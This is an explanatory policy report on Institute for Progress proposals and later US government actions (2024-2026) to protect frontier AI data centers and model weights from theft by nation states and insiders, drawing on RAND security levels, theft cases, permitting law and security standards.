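# Institute for Progress proposals to secure US frontier AI data centers against nation-state theft

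## Why IFP called for stronger security at AI data centers in 2024

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. Since 2024 its staff, chiefly Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, have argued that the United States should help companies build very large AI data centers at home, and should prevent states such as China from stealing the models and research inside. These data centers are industrial buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips and run day and night. Companies use them to train AI models and then run them for customers.

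The Institute for Progress (IFP)'s argument began with *Compute in America*, a three-part series it announced on June 10, 2024. Through the series, IFP aimed to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, bring new energy technologies into use to power it, and speed up work on the security technology that would protect it. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on what it takes to build an AI data center. Fist and Datta wrote the other two, and they made their case for security in the second, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, which IFP published in October 2024.

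Most of that paper is about electricity. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters to grow from about 100,000 AI chips to around a million by 2030, and to draw about five gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear plants. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one task, such as training a model, and it may span several data centers. Their highest estimate was that AI would add 130 gigawatts to worldwide power demand by 2030, while forecasts had US generation growing by only 30. Companies that could not find power in the US would build abroad. The paper treats security as a condition of all this building, because investment on this scale "will count for little" if someone else can steal the results.

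### What a thief could take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A May 2024 report by the research organization RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, without any restrictions and monitoring the developer had put around it.

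Thieves could also target algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training AI models, which a person can carry in memory or notes. The value of these secrets is harder to estimate, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives a rough idea. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a rival who steals a year's worth of methods gains about as much as it would from tripling its stock of chips.

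The two need different defenses, mainly because they differ in size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. They have to leave over a network or on a physical device, and a defender can watch both. A defender can also limit outgoing bandwidth. If the only link out of the building carries one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to transfer, which gives somebody time to notice. Most employees never need the raw file and can work through an interface that lets them use the model without reading the weights.

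But a model with paying customers must send its answers out through the same connection. Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought such caps were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they were useless and would ruin legitimate work.

A cap of this kind doesn't help protect ideas. A training method may fit in a few sentences, and it exists in code, chat logs, documents and the heads of researchers, who go to conferences and change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely on compartmentalization, which limits how many people know the full picture and how many machines hold it. Higher levels of protection involve government-style vetting, shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because the restrictions affect everyone's daily work. IFP's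 proposals focus on securing data centers, so they address the theft of weights much more directly than the theft of ideas.

### RAND's five security levels

Fist and Datta used the security levels from the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. With the help of 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, the RAND team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes by staff, time and money. Each security level (SL) is the defense that should stop the matching class of attacker.

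| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
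| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 row includes insiders, even though a disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars to spend. Such an employee already has a badge and a password, and Nevo and colleagues judged that defending against one costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate.

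Each level adds to the measures of the one below. At SL3, a company keeps its weights on dedicated, centrally controlled devices and protects them with two independent layers of security. Staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions are subject to strict protocols such as multi-person approval. The company also runs an insider-threat program to detect theft or sabotage by people with authorized access. At SL4, there are four independent layers, and the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The equipment itself physically limits how much data can leave, and guards keep other devices away from the machines. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data and models encrypted or isolated while they are in use.

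SL5 has eight layers. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users. Everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come only from the company or extremely reliable suppliers. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's team offered these levels as a rough guide and said they were not a standard. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, but the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of those a year. If a defense has a 90% chance of stopping each attack, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks succeeds is about two in three. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while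 others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### The October 2024 paper and its incidents

Fist and Datta called SL4 "an ambitious but likely attainable goal" for the next generation of clusters, and wanted companies and policymakers to also plan for defense against even the most concerted attacks. They thought companies would need government help to reach SL4, partly because private firms lack the expertise and bear only some of the harm when their models are stolen. Their assessment of SL4 seems a little optimistic, since confidential computing, one of its main measures, was not ready for production use in mid-2024, according to RAND. Amazon had built the CIA a cloud that is cut off from outside networks, but Fist and Datta doubted it was designed for training across many thousands of chips.

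The companies also had more security work to do. In *Security*, a talk given after the RAND report, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Her estimate is an informed guess, because no company publishes its level.

To show that the threat was real, Fist and Datta listed several incidents:

- Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and stole information about the design of its technologies.
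- In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a Chinese group had sent targeted phishing messages to several of its employees in order to extract sensitive data.
- In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of two Chinese companies.
- Hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft, which opened the email of several senior US officials.

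They added two cases in which people with early access leaked capable models online, though the developers had meant to release both models anyway.

These incidents support a narrower claim than the one Fist and Datta wanted to make, because none of them is a theft of closely guarded weights by a foreign state. The OpenAI thief took ideas from a chat system. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities because it judged that this person was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. Fist and Datta do not report that the phishing attempt obtained any data. The Microsoft case is the best evidence of what Chinese state hackers can do against a well-defended American company, but those hackers were after email.

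The absence of known weight thefts is weak evidence that none occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, the incidents publicly known in 2024 mostly involved lost information and stolen credentials, which a better-guarded data center would have done little to prevent.

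In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the engineer in the Google case, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files into a private cloud account over a year, starting in May 2022, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models.

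On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, as MLex noted in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

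So the case no longer stands in court as an example of espionage for a state, but it remains a very good example of an insider threat. Chhabria's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the uploads went on for a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies. Stopping an insider like this is an SL3 problem on RAND's scale. A company that has not solved it would gain little from SL4 hardware, at least in protecting its ideas.

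### Whether a US location helps

Fist and Datta also argued that if the most capable models become national security assets, attacks on them are more likely to fail when the models are in the United States. They reasoned that US intelligence agencies have more resources, expertise and ability to deter attacks than comparable organizations elsewhere, and have the authority to respond to cyberattacks on assets inside the country.

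IFP gave no example of US agencies protecting an AI company. The incidents it cited weaken its claim that a US location offers a security advantage, since they involved OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which are all American. IFP also noted that the National Security Agency and the CIA had lost sensitive material themselves. Phishing and job offers from foreign startups can reach employees in the US too. The advantage seems to depend on agencies and companies working together, which a US location makes possible but does not guarantee.

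The stronger argument for a US location is that a host government that controls the roads, power supply and police around a data center has options for stealing model weights that a distant hacker lacks. RAND assumed in most of its analysis that the thief was a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights are significantly harder for a company to protect where the local intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

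Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) extends this thinking beyond theft to local laws that can compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, even in allied countries, and to the leverage a host country gains once expensive clusters are built. It also covers physical attack, which Fist and Datta did not discuss. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. The year before, the Trump administration had agreed to the building of AI data centers in two countries in the region, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

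Yet Brookings holds that none of these risks necessarily makes it unacceptable to host such clusters abroad. It sees the useful question as which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what terms. The paper opens a nine-month project and leaves that question for later papers, so it qualifies IFP's argument without refuting it. A training cluster in a stable allied country with strong security services may be nearly as safe as one in Texas, unlike one within drone range of Iran.

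The distinction between training models and running them also reveals a gap in the 2024 argument. Fist and Datta expected companies to keep building the data centers that run models near their customers, many of whom live abroad. Running a model requires a copy of its weights on site, so a company that trains in the United States and serves users from a data center in the Gulf has to put a copy there, where the original cluster's security doesn't protect it. RAND later addressed this part of the problem in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 sites that only run finished models.

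A US location gives the federal government bargaining power, at least for training. Fist and Datta ended by briefly describing "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits for on-site power plants and could require minimum security from every data center in return.

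## The 2025 plan to exchange faster power and permits for security

Fist and Datta turned this closing idea into a full plan in *Special Compute Zones*, the third part of the series. The Institute for Progress published it between the end of January and the start of March 2025. A Special Compute Zone is a region of the United States where the government speeds up power and permits for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts and requires security in return. The Institute for Progress also made the zones the first recommendation in its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

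### Why companies spend too little on security

The plan starts from a market failure. If a hostile state steals a powerful model and uses it for cyberattacks or weapons research, the American public suffers, while the company that lost the model bears only part of the harm. Strong security is also expensive, and a company that pays for protection against China's best hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. In a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025), *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*, Fist said that companies care about security, but if being the most secure company in America means being six months behind everyone else, they will all choose to be ahead.

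The first half of this argument has independent support. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, also expects private firms to underinvest in security, because part of the harm from a breach falls on national security and the victim's competitors. The second half, about the race, is plausible, but Fist and Datta support it mostly with reasoning and give no example of a company that fell behind because it spent too much on security.

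If companies hold back on security because they fear falling behind their rivals, a law that binds all of them could remove that disadvantage without offering anything in exchange. Fist and Datta instead wrote a plan that the president could carry out without waiting for Congress, so they needed terms that companies would accept voluntarily.

### What the government would offer

A five-gigawatt cluster would be about 50 times larger than the biggest AI clusters of early 2025. Fist and Datta wanted the zones to reach tens to hundreds of gigawatts in total. Training clusters can go wherever there is power, so the government could choose the easiest places to build: federal land (where local governments have limited control), sites with nuclear plants, areas with good geothermal resources, and coal plants about to close. Owners planned to retire 74 coal plants, with a combined 35 gigawatts of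 capacity, by the end of 2029.

An "AI data center czar" would run the program, coordinate the agencies and work with companies on security. The Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior, together with the agency that manages federal property, would list suitable land.

The government would then shorten permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires environmental review of major federal actions, and building on federal land or with federal money triggers it. Fist and Datta proposed "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of low-impact activity from the longer reviews. In their example, a company that wants a federal loan for a small nuclear reactor has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and licensing before it receives any of the loan. The Department of Energy can't pay out until the NEPA review ends, and that review has to wait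 for the nuclear regulator. An exclusion for design work and early purchases would let the department pay in stages.

Companies might accept security requirements in exchange for speed because delays can cost them more than electricity, according to IFP's figures. Building a data center with Nvidia's H100, then the previous generation of AI chip, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year working life. The electricity for each chip costs about $552 a year, or 5% as much. At these prices, a company whose electricity bill doubles for a year loses less than one whose chips sit idle for a month. On the podcast, Fist put electricity nearer to 10% of the total cost, which is still a small share.

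Suppose a company has installed one million H100s and waits a month for power. It wastes 1,000,000 × $11,250 ÷ 12, or about $940 million. This is an upper bound, since a company that expects the delay can postpone buying the chips. Still, companies pay extra for reliable power. Microsoft agreed to buy the entire output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, at above-market prices.

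By the same arithmetic, if background checks or hardware certification delay the opening by a month, the company loses as much as it would waiting a month for a permit. Fist and Datta don't estimate how much the security measures would cost or how long they would take, so it's hard to tell how much of the promised time the plan would still save.

### The legal route

The plan relies mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law that lets the president prioritize and finance production needed for national defense. Under Title I, the president can order suppliers to fill certain contracts first. Fist and Datta would use this authority for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for their parts and materials. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

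Title III allows the president to offer loans, purchase agreements and other financial support, and this is where the security conditions come in. The act's definition of national defense includes energy production, so Fist and Datta argue that the government could lend for power plants that serve AI data centers and write security requirements into the deal. Nobody had used Title III this way for AI data centers, but they point to three similar programs:

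- Companies that applied for money under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes US chip factories, had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing or research in countries such as China and Russia. They also had to show how they would protect proprietary processes and research data. The Commerce Department can take money back from those who break the terms.
- Under the Grid Resilience Formula Grants, projects should follow established cybersecurity standards for the power grid.
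- Recipients of the 2009 Smart Grid Investment Grants had to carry out comprehensive cybersecurity plans.

These precedents establish that the government can attach security conditions to money. But the conditions required plans, certifications and alignment with existing standards, which is much less demanding than stopping a top state hacking group. Another difference is that the borrower under Title III may be a company that builds reactors or geothermal wells, while the weights belong to an AI developer that buys the power. Fist and Datta want the requirements to cover the "builders, operators, and users" of a data center, but they leave others to design the contracts that would bind all three. The government can demand its money back, but it would have trouble taking back a fast permit once the plant is running.

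The proposal is most aggressive on environmental review. Title III lending can go ahead "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and Fist and Datta think this may let agencies shorten NEPA review or waive it for high-priority sites. They concede that DPA projects have so far needed NEPA review and that federal regulations require it. They also list exemptions for emergencies, classified projects and endangered species, and cite *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a Supreme Court case they read as a sign that courts may limit remedies for NEPA violations when national security is at stake.

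Ben Della Rocca, who helped write President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, warned about this approach in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, a joint interview with Fist and Datta. He said that if an agency uses national security powers without an airtight legal case, lawsuits become more likely, and an injunction can stop a project before construction starts, which would defeat the purpose of a plan built around speed. Earlier in the interview, Datta had said the aim was to streamline environmental review procedures and make lawsuits less likely, and that agencies might still conduct a review before leasing federal land. He also recommended seeking bipartisan support, even where the president's authority looks secure.

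The plan doesn't depend entirely on the waiver. Datta doubted that NEPA would apply to Title I orders, and agencies routinely use categorical exclusions. In fiscal year 2022, more than 99% of federal highway projects proceeded under one. A president who used only Title I orders and categorical exclusions would speed up companies' projects less but expose them to less legal risk.

### The security standards

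In return, Fist and Datta wanted companies to comply with "relevant technical standards, best practices, and certification processes". They listed seven, most of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

| Standard | Issued by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), Level 3 | Department of Defense | How defense contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information; Level 3 is meant for attackers such as state hacking groups |
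| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Access to sensitive data: automated monitoring, and no more access for any user or program than its task needs |
| FedRAMP High | FedRAMP, the federal approval program for cloud services | Security of cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data |
| Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) | NIST | Ways to reduce vulnerabilities throughout the life of a piece of software |
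| AI addendum to the SSDF | NIST | Additional practices for powerful general-purpose AI models |
| SP 800-171 | NIST | Protection of sensitive unclassified government information on systems outside the government |
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST | Design and operation of cryptographic hardware |

CMMC, FedRAMP and SP 800-171 exist mainly to protect the government's information. A company's own model weights aren't normally government information, so the government would have to extend the rules to cover them.

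The plan also leaves unclear how strong the security should be. Fist and Datta ask for enough to "defend against the most sophisticated attackers", but name no RAND security level. Taken literally, that phrase means SL5, which is above the SL4 target in their 2024 paper. RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. Fist and Datta admit that the seven standards are a useful baseline but not a complete or well-targeted set of measures against such attackers. A company could therefore meet all seven without anyone knowing which class of attacker it could stop.

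A year later, another think tank tested standards of this kind against the way AI training actually works. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looked at data centers that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It covered SP 800-171 and also SP 800-53, the NIST catalog from which FedRAMP High takes its controls. Its main finding was that the most common security standards, though effective in the settings they were written for, were not designed for AI training. It identified six gaps:

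- Conventional defenses watch the traffic that enters and leaves a data center. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between the chips inside, where there may be no point at which to inspect them.
- Administrators control the machines through a separate management network, and an intruder who gets into it can spread across the whole cluster.
- Only a few vendors make the specialized chips and network cards, so buyers have little power to demand better security in them.
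- During training, the company regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let it resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the weights, and existing standards say too little about who can access or alter it.
- Normal monitoring tools may not keep up with the data rates, and stopping the cluster to investigate wastes computing time. On IFP's figures, a million H100s cost about $31 million a day whether they run or not.
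- Electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby spy can sometimes read. Standards rarely call for enough protection against this outside classified sites.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to AI clusters. This supports IFP's list of standards as a starting point, but companies that followed only that list would leave some of the most valuable files poorly protected. In July 2026, the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) similarly found a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centers. Fist may also have had doubts about the list. He left it out of a shorter version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, and called for the rapid development of better specifications.

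### Help from the government

Fist and Datta also wanted federal agencies to help companies directly, since companies can't buy all the expertise they need to stop a foreign intelligence service. This help is probably the stronger half of their security proposal, because it covers several things the standards miss.

The first kind of help concerns people. The FBI, NSA, CIA and other agencies would screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data and watch for insider threats. Intelligence officers would advise companies on theft and sabotage, and the government would develop a counterintelligence playbook and a way to monitor for attacks. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, was most skeptical of the screening. He argued that American labs need Chinese nationals, and that FBI checks on every AI graduate from Berkeley would leave the country without an AI industry. The plan doesn't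 go that far, but it covers everyone with access to sensitive information "produced by or hosted in" a project that receives help, which could include much of a lab's research staff.

Agencies would also protect the supply chain by tracking and guarding shipments and checking devices before they enter a data center. These protections could give a buyer with little influence over its chip supplier some assurance that nobody tampered with the chips on the way, but they would not fix weaknesses in the supplier's design.

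Companies designing data centers could draw on the Departments of Energy and Defense, which have built secure clusters, and on the NSA's knowledge of likely attacks. This help would also cover the networks between data centers, which matter because a five-gigawatt cluster will probably span several buildings. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on those links. A government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would regularly test the sites with the most sophisticated known methods. These tests might do more than any of the seven standards to show which attackers a site can stop.

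In the last part of the plan, the national laboratories and the defense and intelligence research agencies would research confidential computing for whole clusters and ways to protect chips from physical attack. IAPS also sees a need for this research. It thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who infer secrets from its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and notes that independent researchers struggle to study the problem because the designs are proprietary. But such research takes years, and IFP wanted the first clusters within five years. IAPS also points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so federal help would not guarantee security.

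### Whether companies would need the deal

The exchange fails if companies can get power and permits without conditions, and there is good evidence that many can. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Fist said that lots of companies were already installing gas turbines on site, often on trailers to save time. OpenAI's 100,000-chip site in Abilene, Texas, appeared to be using existing grid capacity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the biggest US technology companies' spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion in a single year. They also found that the United States dominates the buildout, though IFP had worried that much of it would go abroad.

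Fist answered that these sources are limited. Spare grid capacity and reopened nuclear plants won't supply anything close to 100 gigawatts, so companies will eventually need new plants and permits for them. Title I would strengthen the government's position further, because moving some turbine orders to the front of the queue delays the others, and a company that stayed outside the zones would wait longer than it does now.

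The plan works only if the government reserves faster power and permits for companies that agree to the security requirements. If it speeds up permits for every large data center, as it began to do later in 2025, it has much less left to trade. The companies with the most cash and the best access to power also need the deal least, and they are the most likely to hold model weights worth stealing.

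### Protecting weights but not ideas

The other main objection is that a plan built around data centers protects weights much better than algorithmic secrets. Some of its measures do help protect the secrets, since staff screening may catch a spy and the zero-trust model would limit access across the whole organization, including to its code and documents. But few of the measures apply to what people can legitimately learn at work and remember.

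IFP's best reply is that stealing the weights saves a thief more than stealing the methods, because a rival with only the methods must still pay for training. That is a good reason to secure the weights first, but it is less reassuring about China, which can pay for its own training clusters and would get more out of each one with better methods.

Fist told ChinaTalk that models will probably be stolen eventually, but that delaying the theft of the newest ones is still worthwhile. He expected labs to use their best models internally before releasing them, which leaves attackers fewer ways in. During that time, a lab can use the model to speed up its own research and build better cyber defenses. Fist acknowledged "some hand-waving in this theory of victory".

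The delay is also shorter for a model's abilities than for its weights. Once a company offers a model to customers, a rival can send it many questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. A secure training cluster does not prevent this, because the attacker never needs to get inside. Guo and Tomlinson list distillation among the threats to AI data centers and recommend logging and analyzing customers' queries to detect it.

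## What the US government adopted, 2025 to 2026

The government ordered a smaller version of the same exchange before IFP published its full plan. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He offered companies federal land for AI data centers and attached security conditions to the leases.

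### Executive Order 14141

The Departments of Defense and Energy each had until the end of February 2025 to find at least three suitable sites on its land, if possible. Companies would then compete to lease the sites and build data centers capable of training models that roughly match or beat the best of their time. They were to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. They would pay all costs, including the land at market value and the government's environmental reviews.

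Each applicant had to submit a plan for protecting the site, including rules on which people and materials could enter, and the two departments had to consider security when they chose the winners. The lease would then require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order explicitly required these standards to protect model weights. Companies also had to disclose their investors, limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk, and work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models for national security risks.

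It's hard to tell how strong this protection would have been. Biden left the choice of standards to the AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, NIST, and the lease terms don't specify which class of attacker a site should be able to stop. The terms also applied only to companies that leased federal sites, not to those that built on private land.

The exchange resembles the one Fist and Datta outlined in October 2024, but the order doesn't credit them. The Institute for Progress wrote in its 2025 plan that parts of its agenda had "already begun" with this order, and pointed out three gaps.

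The first gap was in permitting and supply chains. IFP saw no comprehensive plan to speed up NEPA reviews on federal land. Biden had set a goal of approving construction at each site by the end of 2025, but a deadline alone doesn't shorten a review. IFP also found nothing in the order to relieve the shortage of gas turbines.

IFP's second objection was to the clean-power rule, which required companies to buy enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. A gas plant counted as clean only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. IFP thought gas turbines had to supply much of the power in the near term, because advanced geothermal plants and small reactors would take longer to build at scale. This is a strong objection given the 2027 deadline, although solar power with batteries also counted as clean and takes less time to build than a reactor.

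The third gap was security. IFP called the order's requirements an initial set that was "not yet sufficient" to prevent theft, but it didn't explain which measures were missing. NIST hadn't chosen the standards yet, so this criticism is the hardest to check. IFP's own plan mainly added direct help from the intelligence agencies.

### What IFP asked of the Trump administration

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025) answered the new administration's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan. Its submission covers six areas, including open-source models, immigration and export controls. It starts with Special Compute Zones and security requirements for companies that receive federal help.

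IFP also asked the Department of Defense to build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4. The government had designed its classified data centers for confidentiality, without strong demands on speed or size, while AI companies had optimized their clusters for performance. According to IFP, no AI training data center had reached SL4 in practice. The pilot would give the government a place to test access controls, monitoring and simulated attacks, and to work out good practices for protecting sensitive models.

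IFP also asked for research on hardware. Confidential computing had advanced since RAND's 2024 report, and by early 2025 it worked across a whole rack of Nvidia's latest chips, but it wasn't robust enough to cover an entire cluster. IFP proposed a prize for enclosures that protect chips and servers from physical tampering without slowing them down much. It wanted NIST to collect the existing security standards for AI hardware and fill the gaps.

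Fist repeated several of these requests before a House science subcommittee on April 8. By then the Department of Energy, still carrying out Biden's order, had asked industry for information about building AI infrastructure on its land and listed 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the Savannah River Site. Fist (2025) told the subcommittee that leasing this land would create "what we have called 'Special Compute Zones'", a comparison the department did not make itself. He asked the department to write new security requirements aimed at nation-state attackers, and suggested that it could also pilot highly secure data centers. A month earlier, IFP had proposed that the Defense Department run such a pilot.

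### The July 2025 permitting order

On July 23, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House cited the old order's diversity and climate requirements as the reason, but the revocation also removed its security conditions.

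Trump's order offers companies more than Biden's did:

- The Commerce Department would start a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements.
- Agencies would look for existing categorical exclusions from NEPA review that could help these projects, and create new ones.
- The Environmental Protection Agency would change its rules to speed up permits, and identify polluted or abandoned industrial sites for reuse.
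- The Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense would offer land.

A data center qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, a fiftieth of the minimum for a Special Compute Zone cluster. Projects can also qualify in other ways, for example if the lead company commits at least $500 million. The help covers gas turbines, transformers, switchgear, and nuclear and geothermal equipment, so the clean-power rule no longer applies.

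IFP proposed excluding design work and early purchases from environmental review under NEPA, and Trump went further. Under the order, agencies presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA review. For example, a $4 billion government loan toward a $10 billion power plant would normally not require a review by itself. That would remove much of the delay in IFP's example of a company waiting for its reactor loan, although the nuclear regulator would still have to license the reactor.

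But the order doesn't require any company to protect its models or weights, and it refers to national security only in general terms. A project that "protects national security" can qualify for help, agencies should offer support consistent with national security, and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations". The order addresses much of IFP's complaint about permitting and all of its complaint about clean power, but the security gap is wider than before.

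Agencies could still write security terms into individual loans and leases, because nothing in the order forbids it. The Department of Energy soon had a chance to do so. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it invited proposals between September 9 and October 31, 2025 for sites at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. For Oak Ridge, the department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* lists three criteria for proposals: technological readiness, financial viability, and detailed plans for meeting regulatory and permitting requirements. Model security is not one of the criteria in this announcement, but the detailed solicitation or the final lease may contain security terms.

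### Security in the AI Action Plan

Trump's administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on the day he signed the permitting order. In its section on faster permits "while Guaranteeing Security", which sounds very close to IFP's exchange, security means keeping foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of American data centers and the power and telecom networks that serve them. This would make sabotage and hidden backdoors less likely, but it wouldn't stop a hacker with a stolen password, or an employee like Linwei Ding, from copying files.

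Another section deals with theft directly. The White House recommends that the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. CAISI, which succeeded the AI Safety Institute, is the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body. The recommendation resembles IFP's request for direct government help, but it is a single sentence with no budget, no deadline and no mention of the specific services in IFP's plan.

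The White House plan's most ambitious security goal is for data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This corresponds to SL5 on RAND's scale, one level above the SL4 that IFP wanted for its pilot. To reach it, the plan recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centers and wider use of classified computing. The title of this section of the plan calls for building such data centers, but neither of its two recommendations is to build one.

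These standards would protect a commercial model while the government runs it on a classified site. The developer would still keep its own copy of the weights in an ordinary data center, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably target whichever copy is easier to steal. To protect the model, the standards would also have to cover the developer's training cluster.

The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Action Plan isn't formally binding on agencies or companies. The think tank New America regretted the loss of Biden's order and called security a relatively neglected problem. It found that governments had mostly treated AI data centers like any other data center, with no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for them.

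It is unclear whether IFP influenced the plan. Both the submission and the plan favor categorical exclusions, federal land and stronger data center security, but the plan's sections on these subjects don't cite IFP. The lack of citations isn't evidence against influence, because IFP's submission allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution.

### Two presidential actions in 2026

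On April 20, 2026, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for large-scale energy infrastructure, including data centers, according to the Sheridan Express article *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026). IFP had asked for this in 2025, and the president's finding about domestic manufacturing capability looks like the kind required before Title III spending. The article mentions no security conditions, but it is a short item in a local news blog, so this is weak evidence that there were none. The government could still add security conditions to any Title III loans it makes.

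In June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), most of it concerns using AI to defend government systems and critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and local utilities. The government will set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and a voluntary framework that gives trusted partners secure early access to the strongest ones. The classified tests resemble another 2025 IFP request, for a government team to judge the national security implications of new models.

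The White House summary doesn't mention any duty to protect model weights. It states that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licenses or permits for developing or releasing AI models. That wouldn't necessarily rule out IFP's proposed exchange, because a company that accepts security terms in return for a loan or a lease isn't applying for permission to develop a model.

### NIST's draft on AI data center security

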